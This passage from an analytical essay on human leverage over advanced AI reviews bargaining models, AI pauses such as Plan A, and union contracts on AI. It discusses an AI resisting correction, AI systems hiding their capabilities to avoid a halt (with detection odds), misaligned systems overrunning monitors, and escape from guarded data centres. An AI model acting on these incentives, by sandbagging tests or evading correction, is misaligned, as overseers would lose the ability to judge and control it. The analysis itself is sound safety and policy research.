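$$u_A(x) = (1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\, u_H(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is its alignment, the weight it puts on people's payoff. Suppose it is fully independent and has nothing to fear. Leaving people the share $x_h$ costs it $\kappa x_h$ of output and gives people their baseline payoff, $b_H$. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if $\alpha b_H$ is larger than $(1-\alpha)\kappa x_h$. The alignment it needs, $\alpha^*$, is therefore at least

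$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

With $x_h$ at 0.25, the minimum requirement under any bargaining rule is about 0.80 for an AI of capability 10 and 0.98 for one of capability 100. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to 0.87 and 0.99.

An alignment of 0.8 has no meaning by itself, because the number depends on the units used for the two payoffs. Whatever the units, the more an AI could do with the resources people use, the more it has to care about people to let them keep those resources. Mohseni quotes no measurement of $\alpha$ in an existing system, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

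An AI might also learn to care about something developers can measure, such as people's approval, instead of their welfare. If it put a weight of 0.9 on a measure that was only 10% welfare and otherwise unaffected by how it treated people, then in Mohseni's model it would bargain as if its alignment were 0.47.

Alignment would also have to last. Mohseni considers what happens if versions of AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned versions leave 25% of their resources to people and a misaligned version leaves none. The misaligned version spreads unless penalties take more than 25% of its resources on average. If monitors catch 40% of misaligned systems and take half their resources, the average loss is 20%, and misalignment spreads. If they catch 60%, the average loss is 30%, and misalignment dies out.

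That protection can fail suddenly if aligned AI systems do the monitoring. As misaligned systems become more common, fewer monitors are left, so they catch fewer offenders. With the same numbers, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

A penalty here includes any loss, such as a developer retiring a bad version or customers abandoning it. Developers can impose such losses now because they own the systems. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would weaken this power, since a system that kept its own earnings could pay for its own computing. Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, and that restriction would therefore matter a great deal.

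### What does the model assume?

The claim that an AI would need almost perfect alignment assumes that the AI would always want more resources, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. For the claim to hold, the value the AI gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit, relative to the value people would get from it, as the AI becomes more capable. This would be true of an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, an example from Salib and Goldstein, because there are infinitely many primes. It is less obviously true of an AI that wants to run a hospital well.

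Mohseni also solved the model assuming that the value of the AI's output doesn't grow with its capability. The minimum alignment in the example then stays at 0.28 however capable the AI becomes. None of his combinations required an alignment above 0.9, compared with 42% under the original assumption.

Even in that version, the AI always wants more resources. If it instead had no use for more than 60% of them, it would lose nothing by leaving people the other 40%, so even the slightest care for people would be enough to make it do so. An AI with a limited task might still want extra resources to guard against failure, and nobody knows whether training can reliably produce an AI that stops acquiring them. But if developers could do this, it would make people more secure than a modest increase in $\alpha$ would.

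Mohseni assumes without proof that independence rises with capability. Capability can outpace independence for years, as the slower progress of robots shows. An AI that could prove theorems but couldn't replace a failed cooling pump would still have to pay people to do it. Since a very capable AI could help design better robots, independence will probably catch up unless people prevent it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from improving at tasks where people still have an advantage. This would keep $\theta$ down, but any company or country that broke the rule would gain an edge over the rest.

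The model also has people work at full strength above $\bar{x}$ and contribute nothing below it. A real workforce would probably slow down gradually as its pay fell. That would give the AI a reason to offer more than the minimum, just as some employers pay extra for careful work.

Treating people as one party probably makes them look stronger than they are. The few who control a chokepoint may do well while everyone else loses, and the same can happen when people's bargaining power comes from the losses a conflict would cause. Suppose the people who could shut the AI down are 5% of the population. In the example, all of humanity needs a quarter of the world's resources to match its baseline, so this group needs only 1.25%. The AI could offer them 5%, four times what they need, and if they accepted, everyone else would lose the protection of the shutdown threat.

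### Would people be cheap to keep?

AI might make the economy so productive that people could live well on a tiny share of its resources. If $s$ rose to 40, they would need only 2.5% of the resources to match their baseline. An AI of capability 100 would then need no more alignment than one of capability 10 needs when $s$ is 4. If the share that keeps people working also fell to 2.5%, trade could benefit both sides until the AI was 97.5% independent.

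Mohseni agrees that growth makes people easier to satisfy, but points out that it doesn't give the AI a reason to satisfy them. An AI that doesn't need, fear or care about people loses a little output on everything it leaves them. He adds that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those amounts only so far.

His answer holds for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It is weaker for an AI that cares a little, because a little care is enough if people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow. Developers try to train systems to be helpful, so some care is perhaps more likely than none. The danger is that the AI's uses for resources would keep growing after people's needs had stopped shrinking.

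### Would an AI that needs nothing leave people alone?

Mohseni grants that people would lose nothing if the AI had no use for what they own. In the model, $\delta$ would then be zero, and even an AI with all the bargaining power could not push them below their baseline.

In his model, people lose their claim to a share of the gains once an AI neither needs, fears nor cares about them, but they become poorer than before only if the AI also wants what they have. On Earth it probably would, since data centres and homes already draw on the same power grids. An AI that could get most of its energy and materials from space might have much less reason to compete.

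Barnett's version of the argument is that people who mainly want to live comfortably would cost an AI with limited goals very little. Mohseni replies that people may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, which an AI with any goal has a reason to resist. In this part of the model, an AI with all the bargaining power leaves people above their baseline only if

$$\alpha \geq \frac{\rho\,\bar{g}}{\rho\,\bar{g} + c}$$

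where $c$ is how much people value control relative to consumption, $\rho$ is the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and $\bar{g}$ is how fully the AI achieves its goal if they don't. Say that people value control and consumption equally, so $c$ is 0.5, and that the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If the chance of correction is 10%, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept their control. If they would certainly correct it, it needs 0.67. Better oversight gives the AI more to lose, so it has to care more about people to put up with it.

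This result assumes that no amount of comfort could make up for losing all control. Many people might disagree. Someone who has never had any say over an AI company, and little over her government, might gladly accept a much better life from a system she couldn't correct. But she would have no remedy if it later treated her worse.

### Would AI systems compete for human partners?

Several AI systems might bid against one another for people's help. In Mohseni's model, this competition pushes people's share up to $1-\theta$, the point at which the winning AI gains nothing over working alone. At $\theta = 0.8$ that share is 0.2, which is still too little. At $\theta = 1$ it is zero, because competition can't raise the price of something the AIs have no use for.

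Mohseni rejects this objection, and he is right about a fully independent AI. But competition could make a large difference before AI reaches that point. At $\theta = 0.6$, a single AI with all the bargaining power might leave people a share of 0.1, while rival bidders would raise it to 0.4. Competition therefore solves the problem of unequal bargaining power as long as a good deal is possible. It would not do so if the bidders were copies of one model or systems run by one developer, because they might bargain as a single party. People would also have to avoid undercutting one another.

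Rival AI systems might also want people as allies against each other. People could offer access to power stations, votes in human institutions, or help in shutting down a competitor. In the model, this need for allies counts as dependence. It could last after machines have taken over ordinary work, but would end if one system won. Similarly, Britain and France both courted Native nations with gifts and trade while fighting over eastern North America. After France's defeat, the British commander Jeffery Amherst cut back the gifts, and in 1763 several of those nations went to war with Britain.

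## Would a pause in AI development strengthen people's position or weaken it?

A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in the development of more capable AI. People who expect to lose leverage have a reason to want one, because it might preserve that leverage or at least give them longer to use it. Whether it would do so depends mostly on when it starts and what it allows to continue.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

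A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honor today's terms later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this commitment problem to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Goldstein applies their reasoning to people and AI systems.

Suppose people and AIs bargain in two rounds, each over 100 units of resources. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war in the first round, but only a 30% chance in the second. Each side loses 10 units in a war, and the winner of a first-round war takes all the resources in both rounds. Fighting at once is therefore worth $0.8 \times 200 - 10 = 150$ to people. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 in the first round and, because their position is weaker, between 20 and 40 in the second. Even the best peaceful outcome gives them only 140, so they attack in the first round.

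Both sides would prefer a split of the 200 units that gives people 160 and the AI systems 40 to the war, which leaves the AI systems with an expected 30. But people could get 160 only if they received at least 60 in the second round, when the AI systems would have no reason to give them more than 40. The AI systems could promise 60, but people could not enforce the promise.

A smaller shift would be easier to manage. If people's chance of winning fell only to 60%, they could expect about 60 in the second round, and the AI systems could keep the peace by conceding a little over 90 in the first. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, but he fears this one will be sudden. Abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and AI systems increasingly help improve AI. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi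 nuclear reactor to prevent such a shift. The rising side may also foresee an attack like this and strike first.

Some bargains between people and AI systems would change the balance of power between them. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people who let a system improve itself would also be weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the system.

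He recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. In the example, a halt that kept people's chance of winning at 80% would make the second round worth about 80. Two peaceful rounds would then give people 160, so they would no longer have a reason to attack.

AI companies pose a milder version of the problem. A company that needs permits and public goodwill today might promise to share its profits in ten years, when it expects to need neither. But courts can hold it to a contract and legislatures can tax it, as long as it hasn't become too powerful for them. If companies were the only worry, binding contracts could achieve some of what a pause would.

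### Halting when no promise will hold

In Mohseni's two-period model, people can halt after the first period, in which case both sides keep their current terms. If they continue, the two sides bargain again, and by then the AI may be more capable and need people less. People halt whenever they expect the second deal to be worse for them than the first. If they would halt at one level of AI independence, they would also halt at any higher level.

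In a case with the same payoffs as the earlier examples from his model, people's payoff was 0.63 before AI, and the AI becomes ten times as capable if development continues.

| | People's share of resources | People's payoff | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 30% | 0.70 | 7 |
| Continue without a binding promise | 15% | 0.45 | 85 |
| Continue with 35% guaranteed to people | 35% | 0.75 | 65 |

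People choose to halt, although both sides would do better in the last row. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in advance, people would never halt when continuing could benefit both sides. They would also let development continue if they knew the AI cared about them enough.

A pause is therefore more useful if people use it to develop ways of making promises binding. Mohseni warns that any such method would have to bind a system that might later outwit the people or institutions enforcing the promises. The terms would also reflect each side's strength when they agreed. Both are reasons to settle the terms while AI still needs people.

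The model assumes that the AI that makes a promise is also the one that must keep it. Developers replace their AI models every year or so, and a promise from one may not bind the next. In Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), the blogger Peter McCluskey questions whether the AI systems of 2035 will have enough continuity for promises to be meaningful. He is more hopeful about agreements between countries, and quotes an essay suggesting that powerful AI could enforce them between a rising state and a declining one.

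People also have to know when to halt, and a rule based only on how capable an AI is could defeat itself. An AI that expects people to stop it if it scores too well on a test has a reason to score badly. In Mohseni's model, hiding its ability pays if

$$\text{cost of hiding} < (1-\eta)V$$

where $V$ is what the AI gains if development continues and $\eta$ is the chance that testers catch it. If $V$ is 10 and testers catch 30% of attempts, hiding pays at any cost below 7. If they catch 90%, it pays only at a cost below 1.

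In the model, every highly capable AI hides its capabilities when it benefits from doing so, including well-aligned ones that would rather continue. This assumes that highly capable AIs are uncommon, since people might otherwise halt everything as a precaution. When AIs hide their capabilities, the tests are uninformative just when people most need them, and an AI caught doing this isn't necessarily misaligned. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests.

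An AI company would have a similar reason to play down what its models could do. Chips and power stations are harder to hide than a model's skills, so a rule that counted them would be harder to cheat. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are.

### Stopping now or at human level

Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* against waiting until AI reaches human level to pause. Some people who favour a pause would wait because they think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level AI could help with safety research. Dickens argues that AI would by then be so profitable that companies would lobby hard against stopping. AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up research into more capable AI, and would probably be better at capabilities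 research because progress there is easier to measure. Dickens also argues that inspectors would find it much harder to catch illegal research if a person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs.

Dickens also doubts that a leading developer would stop at the last moment and use its lead to work on safety. It would have to accept a sure loss of profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, and its staff would be under pressure to believe the danger was small. By then, AI might also have changed society so much that a plan made today would no longer fit.

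A late pause is therefore likely to be difficult. Bargaining theory gives another reason to prefer an early one, because a pause tends to preserve whatever position people are in when it starts. Dickens defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. By the time such AI existed, workers would already have lost much of their leverage, and a pause wouldn't give it back. If firms hadn't yet installed the new systems, people might still have their jobs, but their employers would have a much better fallback in any dispute over pay.

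Dickens acknowledges an important counterargument. The public already dislikes AI and would dislike it more if it started taking people's jobs, which might create enough political will to overcome the commercial pressure to continue. He also recognises that governments may take so long to prepare a pause that even one begun "as soon as possible" would start only when AI reaches human level.

A stock market listing lets more people buy shares in an AI developer, so more people could lose savings if governments paused AI development.

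### What would a pause stop?

People use "pause" for quite different proposals, and some would protect workers much better than others.

| What stops | What can continue | Likely effect on people's leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Firms install existing models and build robots | Slows the arrival of AI that can do new kinds of work, but lets firms automate work that existing AI can do |
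| Production of AI chips | Developers improve their software and use the chips they have | Keeps computing scarce, which makes people more expensive to replace and slows some robot development |
| Construction of data centres | Owners put better chips in existing buildings, or build abroad | Limits AI's growth, but takes work from the construction crews who could have held it up |
| Production of robots | Developers train more capable models and firms automate office work | Preserves AI's dependence on physical work, but does little for office workers |
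| Deployment of AI at work | Developers continue research inside their own companies | Protects jobs for as long as the ban lasts |

A ban on deploying AI could backfire if research continued. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper on AI and job loss by Sterri and Skjelbred, argues that investors would keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end. When it did, firms could install several years' worth of improvements at once. Workers who might have adjusted to gradual automation would face sudden job losses, and AI systems would spread without the gradual testing they would otherwise have had.

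A pause in training could allow AI to become less dependent on people. In a May 2026 forecast on his blog, Bayesian Investor, McCluskey imagines an international agency that imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. It restricts data centres above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would.

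McCluskey expects robots to have almost the same economic effect with a pause as without one. He thinks AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy, and that the remaining engineering is fairly ordinary. A pause would slow that engineering a little, but robot makers would also have to compete less with AI training for resources.

If he is right, a pause could leave AI no more intelligent but much less dependent on people. In Mohseni's model, dependence limits how much an AI would concede to people in exchange for their work. A misaligned system that couldn't build its own power station in 2028 might be able to by 2035, even if nobody had trained a better model in between. Electricians and repair crews would also lose leverage over their employers.

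Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause, had a similar argument with a reader who predicted that robots would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, even if a pause began by 2027. The reader thought that what remained was mostly to choose which robots to mass-produce, train them for particular jobs, and perhaps make their chips more energy-efficient. He added that robot makers might sensibly wait a year or two for better AI before choosing. (A pause would take away that reason to wait, so it might even bring forward some investment in robots.)

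Barnett was confident that robots wouldn't replace 10% of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. He also pointed out that most advocates want to limit the supply of AI chips, which would affect robots too. Developers need chips to train robots and to run the simulations in which many of them are trained. Barnett accepted that a chip shortage would slow progress in robots less than in chatbots, because a shortage of data holds robots back more than a shortage of computing power.

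Barnett is probably right about 2030. The United States has tens of millions of manual workers, so robots would have to do the work of several million people there alone. Even the 3 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière thought achievable by the end of 2030 would be spread across the world. Simpler machines would do some of the work, but probably not enough to make up the shortfall.

A long pause is more worrying than a short one because robot production could keep doubling throughout. A two-year halt in training would end before robots had weakened people's position much, but a ten-year halt might not. Limits on chips would help preserve people's position, though less than limits on robots would.

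### A slowdown that leaves 8% of Americans in work

Delaying AI would not necessarily preserve jobs. The most detailed proposal for a slowdown, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Yet by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. About 60% of American adults have jobs now.

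In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace about 98.5% of existing ones. They would move the chips to data centres that each side could inspect. Companies could then train better models under a ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to align more powerful ones.

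Most jobs disappear because the plan lets AI reach that level and lets factories build enormous numbers of robots. McCluskey reports that the plan would allow the United States 80 million robots in 2032, about one for every two American workers. For each robot, a company would have to buy a permit for around $200,000. McCluskey expects a large shock to jobs around 2031 if governments do nothing, so he thinks a robot cap in 2032 would come a bit late.

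Kokotajlo recognises that people lose leverage when they lose their jobs. According to the summary of his interview, governments would have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". His plan relies on several things in place of labour leverage.

One is a citizens' dividend, funded by the limits on computing and robots. At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. McCluskey puts the dividend at $45,000 in 2032, while Alexander says it would start at $25,000 in 2033 and reach $1.6 million a year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

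These payments would make people rich but give them nothing to withhold. Like a government funded by oil, one funded by robot permits would have little financial need for its citizens' work, and the dividend would last only as long as voters could defend it.

The plan therefore tries to make voters more powerful. AI advisers would help them judge policies and notice when they were losing influence. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, so outsiders could look for hidden biases or secret loyalties. Kokotajlo also favours banning AI that is exceptionally good at persuasion. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors appear in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to use them. He acknowledges that powerful people could instead use the detectors to find and remove critics, and that publishing training methods wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to become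 a dictator.

Plan A also spreads AI among many companies and countries. Publishing research would let rivals catch up, so no single company could dictate terms. This should help customers and governments, who could turn to another supplier. It would help workers much less, because AI can replace them whether one company supplies it or many do.

Finally, the two governments could destroy each other's new computing capacity if the agreement failed. Each might control a kill switch in the other's data centres, or the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. This would give the governments leverage over each other and over a misaligned system that needed the chips, but ordinary citizens wouldn't control any of the kill switches.

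Kokotajlo argues that the agreement would become more stable every year, because both countries would lose more if they had to destroy the new computing. That reasoning makes sense between rivals, but the growing losses could also make people less able to switch AI off. By 2036, machines would be doing nearly all the work, and a government that shut down its data centres would shut down most of its economy. A misaligned system might reasonably predict that a shutdown was unlikely.

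The plan has other protections against misaligned AI. Alexander describes guarded data centres with connections so slow that an AI system would need decades to copy itself out. AI systems from different companies would watch one another, and people would test the defences constantly. These measures matter because the pause in the mid-2030s depends on a ceiling on capability, and in Mohseni's model AI systems would try to evade that kind of rule. Records of the chips and training methods used to build an AI system would help inspectors spot one that was hiding its ability.

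A slower plan would have its own dangers. Alexander notes that arms-control agreements between the United States and Russia lasted decades but have expired, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. China or the United States might also secretly train dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors hadn't found. By one estimate, though, such a project would take over a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

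If the agreement collapsed, people could be in a worse position than if they had never paused. Kokotajlo says that a race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so he wants governments to destroy whatever they built during the agreement. McCluskey quotes Tom Davidson's warning that the extra computing power could cause an intelligence explosion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. McCluskey replies that people would also know more about alignment by then, so a faster explosion wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous.

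Kokotajlo claims that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives he considers likely, but he doesn't claim it would be less concentrated than it is today. Most people would have much less economic leverage in 2036 than now, but perhaps more political leverage than if one company or country had won a race. The authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

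Another option, Plan S, is a nearly complete pause with no fixed end. It would do more to preserve workers' bargaining power, especially if it covered robots. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to it but fears that a new president would abandon it before anyone had solved alignment. McCluskey thinks that slower economic growth would make it less politically stable and that enforcing it would take intrusive surveillance. He suspects that once AI is good enough to help enforce such a pause, there will be only a short time left in which a pause can still prevent disaster.

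### Who would pay for a pause, and who would demand one?

McCluskey's median estimate is that a pause would immediately cut share prices in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion, and that they would still be down 17.6% a year later. Chip companies would initially lose 56% of their value, leading AI developers 69%, and companies outside AI 12%.

These estimates depend on what investors would otherwise have expected. McCluskey assumes that by 2028 markets would expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, so much of the loss would be profits that companies had not yet made. The initial fall ranges from about 19% to 36%, depending on how important AI is to growth and how much its value depends on new training. The length of the pause makes little difference (27.5% for one year, 29.6% for four), partly because he assumes that AI would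 progress at only half speed afterward.

Most people would bear little of this loss directly. If American households owned all the shares in the proportions the Federal Reserve reports, the richest tenth would lose over $17 trillion and the poorer half about $200 billion. Pension funds would spread the loss further, and people could lose their jobs in a crash. But the people with the most money to spend on lobbying would lose the most. Barnett expects the cost of stopping to keep rising as AI accounts for more of the economy's growth, and compares a pause to halting electricity in 1880. He offers this as an argument against pausing, but it also suggests that a country that intends to pause should do so early.

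McCluskey expects these costs to create moderate political pressure to weaken a pause, and expects job losses to create strong pressure for one. Sterri and Skjelbred want to use the pressure from job losses to win a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had proposed using AI accidents as warning shots to persuade the public to support a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can describe a small accident as a fixable fault, that a large one may come too late, and that a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop.

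Recent events give some support to their doubts. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, and there is still no ban. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and they also affect people with no particular interest in AI safety, including union members and small business owners. Unions already have links across borders, so they might be able to press several governments at once.

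Sterri and Skjelbred think this would work only if the losses were rapid. When jobs disappear slowly, some people find other work, governments offer small concessions, and those still out of work may blame themselves for not retraining. They therefore suggest that campaigners for a ban might support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

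Speeding up automation to provoke a backlash would be a dangerous way to gain leverage. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it could wrongfully harm workers, that unemployed experts might misuse AI, and that angry voters might turn to an authoritarian leader. They reply that society usually allows firms to replace workers, and that protecting jobs without stopping research would bring only a temporary victory. The campaign might also collapse if workers learned that its supporters had helped to put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest dividing the work between people who speed up automation and people who organise the backlash, but leave open whether the two groups could keep the arrangement secret.

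The plan would also use up workers' leverage. People who have lost their jobs can still vote and protest, but they can no longer stop production by striking. A campaign that waited for mass unemployment would have to rely on political anger instead. Workers would do better to act once they expect to lose their jobs, which Sterri and Skjelbred allow for.

Labour-market evidence doesn't yet support the plan. The fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured came mostly from reduced hiring, which is close to the gradual process that Sterri and Skjelbred expect would prevent a revolt. A dividend like the one in Plan A could make a revolt even less likely, since it would compensate people for lost jobs.

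Dangerous AI might also arrive before many people lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred think this is unlikely because developers have to sell useful products to attract investment. But Kokotajlo observes that AI companies are automating their own work first, though he would prefer that they automate it last. A company could satisfy investors with a few very profitable products, such as coding tools, and use the money to build far more capable systems before most workers noticed a threat.

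Governments can change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. His group has run about 100 war games in which players act out an AI crisis. In these games, countries quite often agree to shut down AI, but usually after a superintelligent system has escaped control.

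Members of the US Congress proposed a moratorium on data centres in a 2026 bill. It could give the public leverage over AI companies if legislators were willing to lift it in return for concessions. If the moratorium cost the companies $100 billion a year and spared the public $20 billion a year in higher electricity bills and other harm, both sides would gain from lifting it in return for any annual payment between those amounts. Legislators could ask for a share of profits, or for guarantees to workers whose jobs the new data centres would help to automate.

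People would have less to offer the companies if the companies could build in another country or wait for the moratorium to end on a fixed date. And if the moratorium was meant to prevent a catastrophe, no payment from the companies would justify lifting it before the danger had passed.

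## Which regulations would add to people's leverage, and which would cost them some?

Legislators could give up a moratorium on data centres in exchange for concessions, but most proposals on AI and work affect people's leverage more directly. Some would help workers bargain while employers still need them. Others would require employers to keep people in jobs that machines could do, or give people an income whether or not anyone needed their work. Any of these can backfire, for instance by giving employers another reason to automate.

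### Bargaining across a whole industry

A company that agrees to go slowly with AI may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose ten call-centre firms each charge 100 for a contract that costs them 95, and their workers want a retraining guarantee that would add 10 to the cost. A firm that gave the guarantee alone would either lose 5 on every contract or raise its price and lose the customers. If all ten had to give it, they could all charge more. This is the main argument for sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers agree terms for an entire industry. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) adds that employers have less reason to fight a union when their competitors must pay the same wages.

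US law makes sectoral bargaining difficult. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, the normal bargaining unit is a single workplace. Unions can propose that several employers bargain with them together, but they can't insist on it, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Courts have also interpreted the act as preventing states from creating sectoral bargaining for most workers. The act never covered farm workers, domestic workers or independent contractors, which is why Massachusetts and California could pass laws for ride-hailing drivers. About 70,000 drivers won a union in Massachusetts in spring 2026, and California's law covers more than 800,000.

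The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, recommends that Congress let states try bargaining with several employers at once over AI and related technologies. It also discusses industry standard boards, where workers, employers and the government set minimum terms for an industry. States can already create these boards, according to Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025). The Federalist Society's *Predistribution, Labor Standards, and Ideological Drift* argues that neither the boards nor industry-wide bargaining works, though about a dozen states and cities are trying such measures.

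Under the Harvard centre's model state law, sectoral agreements could cover AI as well as pay and would bind every employer in the industry. But wage terms would cost almost nothing to a start-up that did the same work with software and three staff. To stop it from taking the other employers' business, a state would have to regulate the service itself. The app drivers may soon face this problem, because driverless taxis already carry passengers in California and every rise in drivers' pay makes the taxis a better investment.

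The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, also from November 2026, supports the PRO Act, which has passed the House of Representatives twice but never the Senate. The bill would stop employers from permanently replacing strikers and would legalise secondary action, in which a union puts pressure on a company other than its members' own employer. With AI, secondary action could matter more than anything else in the bill, because people who are hard to replace could use their leverage to help people who aren't. For example, electricians could refuse to work on a data centre for a company that had replaced its clerks with AI.

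Sweden allows secondary action, but it doesn't always succeed. Tesla's Swedish mechanics went on strike for a collective agreement in October 2023. Dockworkers refused to unload the company's cars, electricians stopped servicing its chargers, and postal workers held back its licence plates, but two years later Tesla still hadn't signed.

In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes requiring employers to tell staff how they use AI and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. It also proposes putting workers on company boards. Consultation gives workers information and some time, but whether it gives them leverage depends on what they can do if the employer goes ahead despite their objections.

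### What unions have won so far

Journalists at the news company Politico have probably done best. Their 2024 contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect their jobs, and it requires human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. Politico ignored these terms when it launched a tool that summarised live political events and another that wrote reports for subscribers. The journalists first complained in August 2024. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), from the union NewsGuild, reports that an arbitrator ruled against the company, and the union's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) announced that neither product would return.

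The arbitrator also found that AI, "as used in these instances", couldn't yet match human accuracy. An argument based on accuracy gets weaker as AI improves, but the duty to give notice and bargain applies however good the tool is. That duty doesn't guarantee anyone a job. The union said it represented over 270 journalists in December 2025 and over 225 when it announced the settlement, though the decline may have nothing to do with AI.

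A much larger agreement covers about 62,000 workers at Kaiser Permanente, a US health-care provider. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed more than 150 hours of the negotiations for *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The unions wanted to be involved from the moment managers identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers objected that some of these discussions were confidential and that technology decisions were spread across the organisation. The agreed text, *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025), creates a task force with five members from each side. The task force shares information about planned systems and makes recommendations, but cannot block anything. The text also lists "accelerated" adoption of AI among its expected outcomes. Kochan and colleagues admire the agreement but acknowledge that its statement of principles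 contains no clear, enforceable guardrails.

The same unions then fought Kaiser over pay. In October 2025, Kaiser offered a rise of 21.5% over four years. The unions struck for five days, and one of them later struck for another four weeks, but by March 2026 they had all accepted 21.5%. Meanwhile, Kaiser had stopped negotiating with them nationally and dealt with each local union separately. But it kept the AI agreement, which is now part of every local contract.

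Two Canadian cases allow a rough comparison between workers who could strike and workers who couldn't. At the University of Toronto, 6,100 staff were ready to strike on the day students returned in autumn 2026. They settled at the last moment for better job protection and a letter of intent on AI. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) describes the letter as among the first in Canada. It recognises a need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer training, and monitor how AI affects administrative work, but it offers no outright protection against replacement.

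Ontario's hospital workers can't legally strike, so an arbitration board settles contract terms they and their employers can't agree on. In August 2026 a board refused a clause that would have required 57 hospitals to notify the union whenever they expected to use AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board said the contract's existing wording on technological change was broad enough to include AI. The union can still cite that interpretation in future disputes.

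Employers in British Columbia have refused to discuss AI at all because they say it is changing too fast. A union of college staff dropped three proposals rather than delay a settlement. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) contrasts this with the contract of the province's film technicians, which requires employers to consult the union before deploying an AI tool and protects technicians from liability if the tool breaks copyright law. Some of the wording dates from 2023, and the technicians' representative says it needs updating but still works, which suggests that the pace of change is a weak reason for refusing to negotiate.

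Film and television actors won something closer to a restriction in 2026. A producer who wants to use an AI-generated performer must show that it would bring "significant additional value", but the contract doesn't define the phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. RedShark News (2026) reports that the union expects arbitration to confine such performers to a few unusual cases, though a producer could argue that saving several million dollars counts as significant additional value.

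The plainest wording is in a Washington bookshop's contract, which states that AI may enhance human labour but cannot replace or displace it. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* reports that the contract covers seven people.

All of these contracts expire. The actors' lasts four years and the bookshop's three. If AI improves in the meantime, workers will have to bargain for the same clause from a weaker position.

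### Requiring a person

A legislature can preserve the need for human workers by forbidding machines to do a job alone. In the earlier wage example, the option of using a machine worth 50 to the firm cut the worker's wage from 60 to 35. If the law required a person in her job and nobody else was qualified, the firm could not replace her and her wage would return to 60.

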